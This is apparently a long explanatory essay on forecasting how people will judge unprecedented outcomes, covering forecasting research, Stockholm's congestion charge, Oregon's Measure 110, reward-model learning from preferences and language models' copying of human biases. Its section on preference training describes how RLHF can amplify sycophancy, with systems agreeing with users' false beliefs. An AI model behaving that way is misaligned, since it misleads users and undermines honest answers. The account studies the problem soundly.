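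The equivalence test is much weaker than it looks. Degrees of freedom depend on the number of independent observations, and 48 studies can't supply enough for the reported 2,367. The calculation seems to have treated all 5,030 participants as independent observations, although each study contributed only one average error. The test should instead reflect how much results vary from study to study, and only four studies concern transformative events. The published figures imply a standard deviation between studies of about 0.3 to 0.5. If studies are the unit instead of people, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.4 in either direction. Errors about transformative events could then be 50% larger or smaller than other errors, and this comparison would probably not detect the difference.

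Average error is also a poor test of what Paul's argument implies. People who can't imagine an outcome at all would have to guess, some too high and others too low. Their errors could largely cancel out, making the group's average look accurate even though everyone was guessing. Detecting this would require comparing each person's forecast with their own later report.

To the objection that happiness is not the same as subjective value, Mathony and Messerli reply that Paul herself treats the lower happiness of parents as a sign of lower subjective value. Psychologists also dispute the impact bias, and Wilson and Gilbert accused the meta-analysis that supplied the data of omissions and coding mistakes. Mathony and Messerli reply that it doesn't matter whether the bias is real, because they only compare two groups of studies. They are right about that, but a mistake in coding one of the four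 transformative studies could still shift that group's average a good deal.

Mathony and Messerli are less confident about how the participants made their forecasts. If people relied on what they had heard about others instead of imagining the event themselves, the result would not bear on Paul's claim about imagination. They think this is unlikely but admit that they lack the data to rule it out. The possibility matters even more for the roof. People who forecast life with a serious illness have certainly heard stories about illness and may have relatives who have been ill, but nobody has heard a story about living under a town-sized roof.

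A conference poster by Mathony and Messerli suggests that familiar events might be no easier to forecast than new ones, partly because people remember them inaccurately. People also tend to misremember their earlier forecasts as having matched what happened, so they don't notice their errors or learn from them. This would explain equal accuracy, since forecasts of familiar events would already be as poor as forecasts of new ones.

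*How mental simulation evokes negative affective misforecasting of hedonic experiences* (2018), however, reports lab and field studies in which imagining an experience beforehand led people to mispredict extraordinary experiences but not ordinary ones. Extraordinary experiences aren't necessarily transformative, so this doesn't establish Paul's claim either. Four studies are too few to show that novelty makes no difference, and the accuracy of forecasts about transformative events is still largely unknown.

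### Asking someone who has been there

Someone who can't imagine an experience can ask a person who has had it. Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues tested this approach in two experiments published in *Science* in 2009.

National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes both. In the first, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Some used the man's photo and a profile he had written to predict how much they would enjoy the date. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, but before the date, each woman received the information she had been missing. The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors half as large as the others did. Even so, 75% of the women thought the photo and profile would have given the better forecast.

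In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, expecting an assessor to use it to classify them as one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half made their predictions knowing only how another student had felt after being assigned the least flattering type. All of the students then received that type, whose description included people who "sacrifice their beliefs because they seek contentment rather than challenge". The prediction errors were 63% smaller among students who had relied on someone else's reaction than among those who had read the descriptions.

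Both experiments were small. The abstract, which Bownds (2009) reproduces in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, lists only 25 forecasts of speed dates. The paper also states that another person's report should be a better guide than imagination if people react similarly and imagine badly, and a worse guide in the opposite case. Students at one university who spend five minutes with the same man are probably quite similar, but residents of a whole town differ more.

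Even when reports are available, people don't fully use them. In the first study of *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings* (2009), Walsh and Ayton had 591 people imagine learning that they had a chronic illness and predict their happiness a year later. Some read a description of kidney disease and dialysis. Others learned only that ten people with the condition had reported an average happiness of 6.5 out of 9, and a third group received both. Predictions were closest to 6.5 among people who had only the patients' rating, and furthest from it among those who had only the description. But even people who saw only the rating predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were. Changing the number of patients in the sample didn't affect this gap. Because the participants didn't actually get the disease, Walsh and Ayton had to assume that the patients' rating was the right answer.

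An AI system could give such reports more weight than people do, but it would still have to work out whose reports apply to whom. In the philosopher Sarah Moss's childbirth example, half of women call the experience miraculous, but the share might be only a tenth among those who decline an epidural. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural can't simply use the overall rate. With a transformative experience, it may not even be clear which traits divide people into such groups.

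None of this helps with the roof, because nobody has lived under one. But some remedies don't require anyone to have experienced the outcome. Walsh and Ayton cite research by Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson (2005), who found that exercises drawing attention to how people adapt made forecasts about illness less exaggerated. Exercises meant to stop people from focusing on the illness had little effect. Residents could do a similar exercise by recalling how they got used to earlier changes in the town. This might correct for their failure to consider how they would cope, but they still wouldn't know whether they would miss the rain.

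The other possibility is to create predecessors by running a trial, after which people can report on their own experience.

### Stockholm's congestion charge

From January to July 2006, Stockholm tested a charge on cars that crossed into or out of the inner city. It held a referendum on the charge seven weeks after the trial ended. *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* describes this as the only case in which citizens decided on road pricing by referendum after experiencing a specific system.

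According to the Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020), a poll just before the trial of Stockholm's congestion charge found 43% support among the city's voters, and 53% then voted for it. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports the vote as 52%. The charge became permanent in August 2007. By 2014, more than two-thirds of the population supported it (Eliasson, *The Stockholm congestion charges*, 2014).

Part of the opposition to Stockholm's congestion charge before the trial probably came from factual error. Eliasson recounts in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014) that congestion fell sharply once the trial began and opinion shifted quickly. A driver who had expected to pay the charge and sit in the same traffic was wrong about what the charge would do, but she may have been right that she would like shorter queues. The opposition could also have come from evaluative error, for example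 if people overestimated how much paying would annoy them. Polls that measure only support for the charge can't distinguish the two errors.

Political debate affected the answers people gave before the trial, so those were not pure forecasts either. The Green Party had demanded the trial in exchange for supporting the national government, although Stockholm's mayor had promised not to introduce a charge. Eliasson writes that the resulting debate made attitudes more negative, and ACCESS Magazine reports a significant fall in support between 2004 and 2005. Some people who opposed the charge in late 2005 may have been objecting to the broken promise. Measuring the change from that low point makes the residents look like worse forecasters than they were.

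Support also kept growing after the referendum, which is harder to explain by what people learned about traffic. The benefit had been visible since 2006, and *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) found that the reduction in traffic had increased only slightly by mid-2011, after controlling for other influences. Two other explanations fit the later growth better. The charge had become part of the status quo, and people tend to prefer what they already have. The political argument had also died down as parties that had opposed the charge came to accept it, so voters no longer heard their own side condemning it.

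A trial doesn't always win people over. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced its own congestion charge in 2013, and voters there rejected it in an advisory referendum after experiencing it.

### Oregon's Measure 110

In Oregon, approval fell after a new policy took effect. In November 2020, about 58% of voters backed Measure 110, which directed cannabis taxes to addiction services and ended criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs such as heroin and methamphetamine. From February 2021, possession carried a $100 fine, which people could avoid by calling a hotline for a health screening. In August 2023, an Emerson College poll found 56% in favor of repealing the measure completely. The legislature made possession a crime again in 2024.

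Much besides the policy had changed in Oregon, so voters who turned against it may not have mispredicted how they would like it, although that is the simplest explanation. Fentanyl, a very potent opioid, spread through the state's drug supply at about the same time, and overdose deaths would probably have risen under the old law too. A voter could have judged the measure correctly for the conditions of 2020 and still turned against it by 2023 because she was wrong about the future drug supply, rather than about her own values.

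Voters had also approved a package that ended penalties and funded treatment. The penalties ended on schedule, but much of the treatment money took more than a year to reach providers. People who had imagined treatment replacing arrests therefore first saw fewer arrests without the added treatment. Beliefs about causes also changed, with many residents blaming the measure for public drug use, whether or not it was responsible. As with Stockholm, the comparison is also imperfect because it sets an election result against a poll of a sample of voters.

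Attachment to the status quo can't easily explain the fall in support for Measure 110. Once the measure was in force, it was the status quo, so this attachment should have helped it, as it may have helped Stockholm's charge. Either the attachment was weak or what people saw on the streets outweighed it. Some voters may also have remained attached to the older law, which had been in place for much longer.

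No simple correction to stated approval would have worked in both cases. A system that had learned from Stockholm to add ten points to support for any untried policy would have predicted 68% approval for Measure 110. To predict both changes in approval, it would have needed to predict that traffic would fall in Stockholm, and that fentanyl would arrive and treatment money would be late in Oregon. Much of the apparent error in approval forecasts may come from missing such facts, and better forecasts of events could supply some of them.

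### New technology

Research on how people expect to feel about new technology could be more relevant to unprecedented outcomes, but little of it compares people's forecasts with what they later report. One exception is a study of AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one reduced people's loneliness more than they had predicted. It helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos.

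The commuters who talked to strangers made a similar mistake, so people may simply underestimate conversation, whether with a stranger or a machine. De Freitas and colleagues also measured loneliness soon after the conversation. A user may feel less lonely this evening and still disapprove, some years later, of a society in which many people confide mainly in chatbots. Nobody could yet have checked a forecast of that later judgment at the time of the studies.

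### New to the person or new to everyone

Almost every outcome in this research was new only to the person judging it. Other academics had been denied tenure, and other patients had lived with dialysis. London had charged drivers to enter its center since 2003, three years before Stockholm's trial, and Portugal had decriminalized drug possession in 2001. Even first-time users of AI companions could have read about other people's experiences.

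This makes it risky to apply the measured accuracy to the roof. An assistant professor who forecasts life after a tenure decision has usually watched colleagues go through one. Some of what looks like skill at imagining the future may be knowledge of what happened to other people, which forecasters of an unprecedented outcome would lack. They should therefore do worse, but how much worse is uncertain. People are so reluctant to use others' reports that losing them might reduce accuracy less than one would expect.

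How unprecedented an outcome is also depends on how one describes it. Life under the roof would be unprecedented for a whole town, but a warm walk to the shops in January would not be. Residents might predict quite well how much they would enjoy the walk, yet have little idea how they would feel about never seeing snow again. A survey with separate questions about such parts would at least show which answers draw on experience, but combining the answers would still require a judgment about the whole that nobody has the experience to make.

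To measure the loss of accuracy directly, researchers would have to collect forecasts before anyone had experienced an outcome, then question the same people after they had lived with it. They could do this only once for each outcome, because the first people to live with it could tell everyone else what it was like.

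## What a system learns from mistaken judgments

Suppose the town has residents compare possible projects two at a time and trains a reward model on their choices, so that it can also score projects the survey never mentioned. Training looks for the scores that make the residents' choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability of choosing one project over the other. If a share p of residents chose A over B, the best fit makes that probability equal to p. Solving for the scores gives

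r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a rater chooses A. It is 0 if raters split evenly and about 0.2 if 55% choose A. The scores would fit the choices equally well if 10 were added to each, so they can rank projects but can't show whether any of them is good.

### Noise averages out, but shared error doesn't

A rater's impression of a project has three parts:

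perceived value = true value + shared error + individual noise

"True value" means whatever the system is supposed to predict, such as later approval. Individual noise means errors that differ from person to person, as when one resident misreads the question and another is annoyed with the mayor that day. If two projects are equally good, these errors lead about as many people to favor one as the other.

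Now suppose everyone overrates project A by 0.2. On average, 55% of raters will choose it. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error (one standard error) is 5 percentage points, so the result is hard to distinguish from an even split. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin is half a point, and the preference for A is clear. The extra 9,900 comparisons give a more precise estimate of the shared error, but nothing in them distinguishes that error from a real difference in value.

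The one lasting effect of noise is to compress the scores. If a fifth of raters answer at random, a true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.78, but the better project still scores higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a version of this for an unlimited supply of comparisons. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with a user's false belief instead of correcting it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and their average log-odds favor agreeing answers, the learned reward favors agreement too. Because the result depends on the average, raters could prefer agreement in most pairs and still produce a reward that favors correction, if they overwhelmingly reject the agreeing answer in the few remaining pairs.

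Whether people share an error can depend on when they answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats raters' temporary states as a further source of bias that a reward model can learn. Bad moods on different days mostly add noise, but if the whole town has just shoveled snow, sore backs push everyone's answers about the roof in the same direction.

### How optimization enlarges a small error

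Developers usually train a system to earn a high reward while penalizing it for departing from the model it started as. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy (the rule for how often to give each answer) is

final probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

For any two answers this means

final odds of A over B = starting odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Take two equally good answers, one of which raters overrate by 0.2, and a system that began by giving each half the time.

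| β | How often the system gives the overrated answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At β = 1, the system gives the overrated answer 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer it. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates their preference, and at β = 0.1 it gives the overrated answer about seven times as often as the other.

The same arithmetic enlarges real differences in quality, which is the purpose of the training. An answer that really is better by 0.2 is also chosen 88% of the time. Errors do harm when they outweigh a real difference. If B is better by 0.1 but raters overrate A by 0.2, A scores 0.1 higher, and at β = 0.1 the system gives the worse answer 73% of the time. In the extreme case, with no penalty, the system always picks the highest-scoring option, so it gives the worse answer whenever an error is large enough to reverse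 the order.

These percentages describe perfect optimization, which real training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues tested whether optimization has effects in the same direction in practice. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher, and rarer on the others. The higher scores for agreement may come partly from flaws in the reward models rather than from the raters, since those models learned from limited data.

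An error can also grow when a model extends it beyond the cases it learned from. Suppose the town's model scores projects partly by how much they warm the streets, and residents overrate each degree by 0.02. A heated bus shelter that adds 5 degrees then scores 0.1 too high. A roof that adds 25 degrees scores 0.5 too high, even if no resident ever compared a roof with anything. At β = 0.1, that error multiplies the odds of choosing the roof over an equally good project by about 148.

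### A bias toward the familiar

For unprecedented outcomes, a shared error about novelty itself would be especially damaging. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found evidence of one in ratings of text. They call it *typicality bias*, a tendency to favor familiar, predictable writing. To measure how typical an answer is, they used the probability that a base model would write it, meaning a language model that has not yet had training as an assistant. Their model of the reward is

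r = true usefulness + α × log(starting probability) + noise

A positive α means that typical answers earn extra reward for being typical.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and checked whether the more typical answer in each pair was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

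The bias may be smaller than that, because two equally correct answers can differ in other ways. A clear, well-organized answer is probably both easier to predict and more helpful, so part of α probably reflects real quality. In four other datasets that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54–62% of the time. Most of those pairs were not matched for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

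Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

final probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ × exp(true usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α and β are equal, γ is 2, so an answer that the base model gave twice as often as an equally good rival becomes four times as common as that rival after training. The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. But an increase of one standard deviation in typicality adds about 0.35 to the reward, which multiplies an answer's odds by about 33 when β is 0.1.

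Zhang and colleagues then measured how varied a model's poems were at successive stages of training, on a scale where 100% is the greatest possible variety. The base model scored 45%, which fell to 21% after training on example answers and 11% after training on preferences. The second drop fits the theory, but the first was larger and happened before the model had learned from any comparisons, so typicality bias can't explain the whole loss. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the human text they should match, depending on the model and the dataset.

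A different prompt can recover much of the variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five poems and the probability of each, instead of a single poem, variety stayed at around 30% even after preference training. The town could use this kind of prompt to get more unusual proposals, but a biased reward model would still score them lower.

These experiments all concern text, and it is unclear whether people have the same bias about outcomes. The psychological research behind the hypothesis suggests that people like things more after seeing them often, which would apply to roads and roofs as well as sentences. Stockholm's voters, for example, grew fonder of the congestion charge as it became familiar. But a person rating an answer can see all of it, while a resident has to imagine the roof and may overrate it because she pictures the warm streets and not the tedium. A base model's probabilities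 also measure how familiar the wording is, and a planner could describe even an unprecedented roof in very ordinary sentences.

For outcomes, even the sign of α is unknown. A researcher could estimate it from pairs of outcomes that people approve of equally after living with them but that differed in familiarity beforehand. These pairs can't include an unprecedented outcome, because nobody has lived with one.

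### Why behavior can't separate values from mistakes

A resident's vote depends both on what she values and on how she turns her values into a vote. A system that has only the votes cannot separate the two, so it cannot work out the residents' error and correct for it.

The driver described earlier would come to value a car-free center at +5, but because of her present habits she forecasts −1 and votes against it. A neighbor who forecasts perfectly and would value it at −1 also votes against it. So does an imaginary resident who would love the center but always votes against what she would love.

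Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity exists for all behavior. They call whatever turns a person's values into behavior a *planner*, and show that for any behavior and any set of values, some planner would produce that behavior from those values. The proof needs only a planner that produces the same behavior whatever the person values. Watching the person for longer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the result holds even if the system already knows what the person would do in every situation.

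A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The person values nothing and acts by rote.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person values the opposite and fails every time.

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the behavior. A realistic one has to specify much more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the case is an argument rather than a proof, because an explanation's simplicity depends on the language used to write it. But in any reasonable language, reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation that is about as simple as the original and leads to the opposite recommendations.

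According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a system needs *normative assumptions*, or assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake. People make them constantly, for example when they assume that a friend who misses a train wanted to catch it. Economists face a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone don't determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience all at once. Beliefs are easier to infer if the preferences are known, as when researchers assume that a serving tennis player wants to win the game.

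### Trying to learn the mistakes

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested how well a system can infer values using such assumptions. They simulated walkers in small mazes where a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Some walkers planned perfectly, and others were shortsighted, overconfident or easily tempted by a small reward nearby. The researchers gave a neural network records of the walkers' behavior in 8,000 mazes and had it infer which squares the walkers valued. They then calculated how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred values.

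The figures below are for the walker that planned perfectly.

| Method | Moves predicted correctly in new mazes | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that the walker plans perfectly | 61% | 87% |
| Learn how the walker plans from mazes where its values are known | 62% | 87% |
| Learn values and planning together, starting from perfect planning | 64% | 89% |
| Learn both without that starting point | 72% | 3% |

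The method in the last row predicted the walker's actions best but learned almost nothing about what the walker wanted. The same happened with the shortsighted and overconfident walkers. A system that predicts the January survey better than any other could likewise be wrong about what residents value.

The other learning methods did better. Averaged over all the simulated walkers, a system that knew the values in some mazes obtained 90% of the available reward, compared with 67% for one that assumed perfect planning and 80% for one that assumed only random mistakes. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because the neural network was an imprecise planner. For the perfect walker, an exact calculation yielded 98%. They also tested no real people, whose mistakes are likely to vary more from task to task than a simulated walker's.

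A system that already knows a person's bias can even learn more about their preferences because of it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone choosing whether to approach two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, whichever they prefer, so their behavior reveals nothing about the preference. An optimist heads for the one they want more, so their choice shows which one that is.

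### Reports from afterwards

To estimate errors in the town's forecasts, a system can use reports from people who have lived with an outcome, much as Shah and colleagues used mazes with known values. If residents of another town gave a car-free center 40% approval beforehand and 70% five years later, their forecast was 30 points too low. With enough such cases, a system could learn how errors depend on the kind of project and correct new forecasts accordingly.

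This answers Armstrong and Mindermann by adding the assumption that the later report is the right one. It also requires people to make similar errors about similar things, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption. The invented figures for the town show what can go wrong. Residents overestimated their later approval of the ring road by 5 points and underestimated it for the car-free center by 30, so their forecasts were 12.5 points too low on average. A system that added this average to its forecast for the roof would predict 77.5% approval instead of 65%. The true figure is 45%, so the correction would increase the error from 20 points to 32.5.

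More precedents would help the system predict approval of the next ring road. There are no later reports about the roof, so the system has to select which precedents to compare it to. There are no reports of considered approval for any outcome. Even where people have lived with a project, the data may omit some of those it affected most, such as the shopkeepers who moved away.

Without later reports, a system could try experimenting on people instead of only observing them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose she registers 80% of good meals as good, but also 20% of bad ones. If two restaurants serve good meals 90% and 50% of the time, she will choose between them exactly as an unbiased person would if the rates were 74% and 50%, so someone who sees only her choices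 cannot tell the two situations apart.

Biechy and colleagues prove that deliberate disappointments can expose a different bias, in which people discount bad news about an option they already believe in. A biased diner, for example, keeps returning to a restaurant after enough bad meals in a row to send an unbiased diner elsewhere. But the test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the person already believes. It also requires control over what people experience, so the town can't use it for a roof that doesn't exist.

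In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to flag choices that look biased and give them less weight in training. They tested this on questions with known reasoning traps, using data in which choices for the biased answer usually outnumbered choices for the unbiased one by three to one. They report that the resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained in the usual way. In such data, the unbiased answer scores higher only if each choice for it counts more than three times as much as each choice against it. If every rater makes the same mistake, no choices favor the unbiased answer, and giving the mistaken choices less weight can't reverse the ranking. The method also needs a standard for what counts as biased. Logic and probability theory provide one for many reasoning problems, but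 not for questions such as whether a town should want weather.

Another approach limits the damage the error can do without identifying it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping every set of values that fits the evidence and choosing the option with the best worst-case result across those sets. This works only if some assumption has already narrowed the possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if any values at all could explain the survey, the system's regret could be at least half of the largest regret possible, whatever it does.

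Suppose the town assumes that surveys about ring roads are wrong by at most 5 points and that a survey about something as new as the roof could be wrong by up to 30. Later approval would then be between 50% and 60% for the ring road and between 35% and 95% for the roof. The cautious system would build the ring road even if residents would have loved the roof, because only the ring road has precedents to narrow its range.

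## Whether language models copy or exaggerate human errors

The town could also skip the January survey and ask a language model how residents would judge the roof after living under it for five years. The model has learned from text in which people often say how they expect to feel about things. Most models have also been trained on human ratings, which can pass on the raters' errors. The model may well make the same mistakes as the residents, but it might not.

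Residents' approval of the roof is 65% in the survey and 45% later, so the survey overestimates later approval by 20 points. A model that predicts 65% later approval has *copied* the residents' error. A model that predicts 80% has *enlarged* it, and a model that predicts 30% has *replaced* it with an underestimate.

The distinction matters when someone tries to correct the model. Subtracting 20 points fixes a copied error and reduces an enlarged one. But it would lower the 30% prediction to 10%, making it 35 points too low instead of 15.

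Whether a prediction is wrong also depends on its target. If 65% of people say they approve of an outcome, a model that predicts 65% has predicted stated approval perfectly. Many studies test only whether models' answers match people's answers, so a model could do very well by copying every mistake people make.

### What models assume about people

*Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*, a 2024 study, reports a fairly clear case of copying. GPT-4, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and 567 people answered questions about 1,280 short scenarios, which varied what happened to a character and how the character felt about it. The models agreed with people's intuitions about as well as people agreed with each other, and sometimes better. However, the characters were fictional, so there were no real feelings to check the answers against. A model could therefore score well by repeating a false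 belief that people share about what makes others happy, such as the Midwestern students' belief about California.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) compared models' predictions with how often people picked each option in 9,831 choices between gambles. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with always taking the gamble with the highest expected value, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices correlated at 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus also predicted that people would choose more rationally than they did. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o made less rational predictions, which were closer to what the people had chosen.

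Liu and colleagues also had models infer what a person likes from which of several sets of objects that person picked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's inferences at 0.97. People tend to interpret others' choices as if others were more rational than they are, and the models copied this error, although they mostly left out the errors people make when choosing.

A model that assumes people are more rational than they are might mispredict what residents say but still predict their later approval well. For example, the driver forecasts that she will value a car-free center at −1, but she would come to value it at +5. A model that assumes she knows her own future tastes might predict +5, which would be wrong about her vote but right about her later judgment. This works only if the model knows what she will come to value. Nobody can calculate the value of living under a roof the way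 they can calculate the expected value of a gamble.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a more mixed pattern in twelve models of about the same age, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave the models sixteen classic psychology questions, six about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten about beliefs, such as how likely something is. They sorted the answers into rational ones, ones that matched the usual human mistake, and others. Gemini 1.5 Pro mostly gave the human answer to five of the preference questions and the rational answer to all ten belief questions. GPT-4 did the same on three preference questions and eight belief questions. Across the model families, larger and more advanced models were more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs.

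The two studies may disagree about preferences partly because they asked different kinds of questions. Textbooks describe the classic questions along with the answers most people give, so a model can reproduce those answers from memory, but it can't do that for thousands of unremarkable gambles. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

If the pattern Bini and colleagues found also holds for the roof, a model would tend to correct residents' factual errors, such as a wrong guess about how often the roof will leak, but keep the peculiarities of their preferences. Some of those peculiarities are part of what residents want, but others, such as projecting today's tastes onto the future, are evaluative errors that a forecast of later approval needs to avoid.

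Developers can bring a model's predictions closer to people's answers by training it on those answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, by Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, used 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and its best model's predictions were 36% closer to people's responses in studies left out of its training. For the town, this kind of training would improve predictions of the survey but would not correct the residents' own error. A model that was too rational to make that error might even learn it from the training.

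### The right order and the wrong size

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026) used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. Each effect is the difference in answers between people who saw one message or scenario and people who saw another. The researchers had GPT-4 play the participants and calculated the same differences from its answers. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, including in studies unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), used a slightly different set of 476 effects and found a correlation of 0.85. But the simulated effects were consistently too large.

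This closely resembles the impact bias, in which people tend to know which events will feel better but exaggerate the difference. However, the impact bias is an error about one's own future feelings, whereas GPT-4 was simulating other people's answers to something they had just read. The causes may also differ. GPT-4 may exaggerate because it simulates a participant who responds only to the message, when a real participant may be skimming the survey on a phone. That would be similar to focalism, but no one has shown that it explains the result.

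It is also unclear whether GPT-4 copied or enlarged a human error. Its accuracy was similar to that of pooled human forecasts, but correlation doesn't measure whether forecasts are too large. Forecasts that are all twice the true size still correlate perfectly with the truth. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 experts who forecast the results of a study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts. It was only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5, so findings about one model may not hold for the next.

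If a language model's forecasts overstate every effect by the same factor, they still rank the town's projects correctly, just as people's own forecasts would. But the town would misjudge whether a project is worth its price.

A model can also distort a total by exaggerating differences between groups. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that simulated survey respondents tended to exaggerate these differences and made some answers look nearly universal. Suppose that 70% of the town's residents drive, and that 60% of drivers and 40% of everyone else oppose the car-free center. Total opposition is then 54%. A model that expects 95% of drivers and 5% of the others to oppose it would predict 68%.

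Models also have trouble imitating particular people. Researchers call a model used to imitate one person a *digital twin*. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not replicate the views of the people they were modeled on. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) identifies five systematic distortions in digital twins.

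Research on confidence gives better evidence that models exaggerate a human error. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. People were about as accurate as the more advanced models but far less overconfident. The difference in overconfidence was small for answers that felt certain and grew sharply as certainty fell. This pattern is worrying for forecasts of unprecedented outcomes, because a forecaster should be unsure about them. But the study's questions had known answers, so it doesn't show how overconfident a model would be about such outcomes.

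### How gains and losses would feel

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, studied ratings of feelings directly. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose amounts between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They then fitted curves of the form

rating = β × amount^ρ

The scale β sets the rating for winning £1, and the exponent ρ sets how fast the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, winning £10 gets ten times the rating of winning £1. If ρ is below 1, each extra pound adds less than the one before. The usual estimate for people is about 0.88, which gives winning £10 about 7.6 times the rating of winning £1.

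When the nine models with assistant training rated each amount in a separate prompt, their exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. With an exponent of 0.37, winning £10 is only 2.3 times as good as winning £1, and with 0.01 the two are almost equally good. Some models rated even small wins close to the top of the scale.

The curve bends the same way as the human one, so in that sense the models exaggerated a human pattern. But the comparison is loose, because the figure of 0.88 comes from people's choices rather than ratings of their feelings. The scale also stops at 50, so a model that gives £1 a rating of 40 has little room to rate £10 higher. And a correct forecast of human feelings would include some diminishing sensitivity, so it isn't an error in itself.

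For losses, the models showed a different pattern from people, not an exaggerated one. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated them about equally strongly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated wins of £6 or more at about +50 and equally large losses at about −26. For amounts up to £2, it rated wins at about +38 and losses at about −10.

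*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared happiness ratings from several OpenAI models with people's and found a similar tilt. Every model's ratings had a higher baseline than people's, but they responded to a gamble's expected value about as strongly.

Marks and Vollberg then had two models, GPT-5 Nano and Kimi K2.5, rate all the amounts together in one prompt. The ratings became almost proportional to the money, with exponents between 0.87 and 0.98. The preference for gains disappeared in GPT-5 Nano and reversed in Kimi. The list format could encourage a model to spread out its ratings. But the ratings also became more linear, though less so, when the models rated one amount at a time with their earlier ratings in view, which kept the answer format the same.

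A planner could therefore get quite different scores for the roof by asking about it alone or alongside the ring road and the car-free center. If the pattern carried over from money to town planning, a model asked about one project at a time might give nearly any improvement a high score. Asking about all three together would separate their scores but wouldn't make them accurate. People's feelings aren't proportional to money, so ratings proportional to money also predict feelings poorly.

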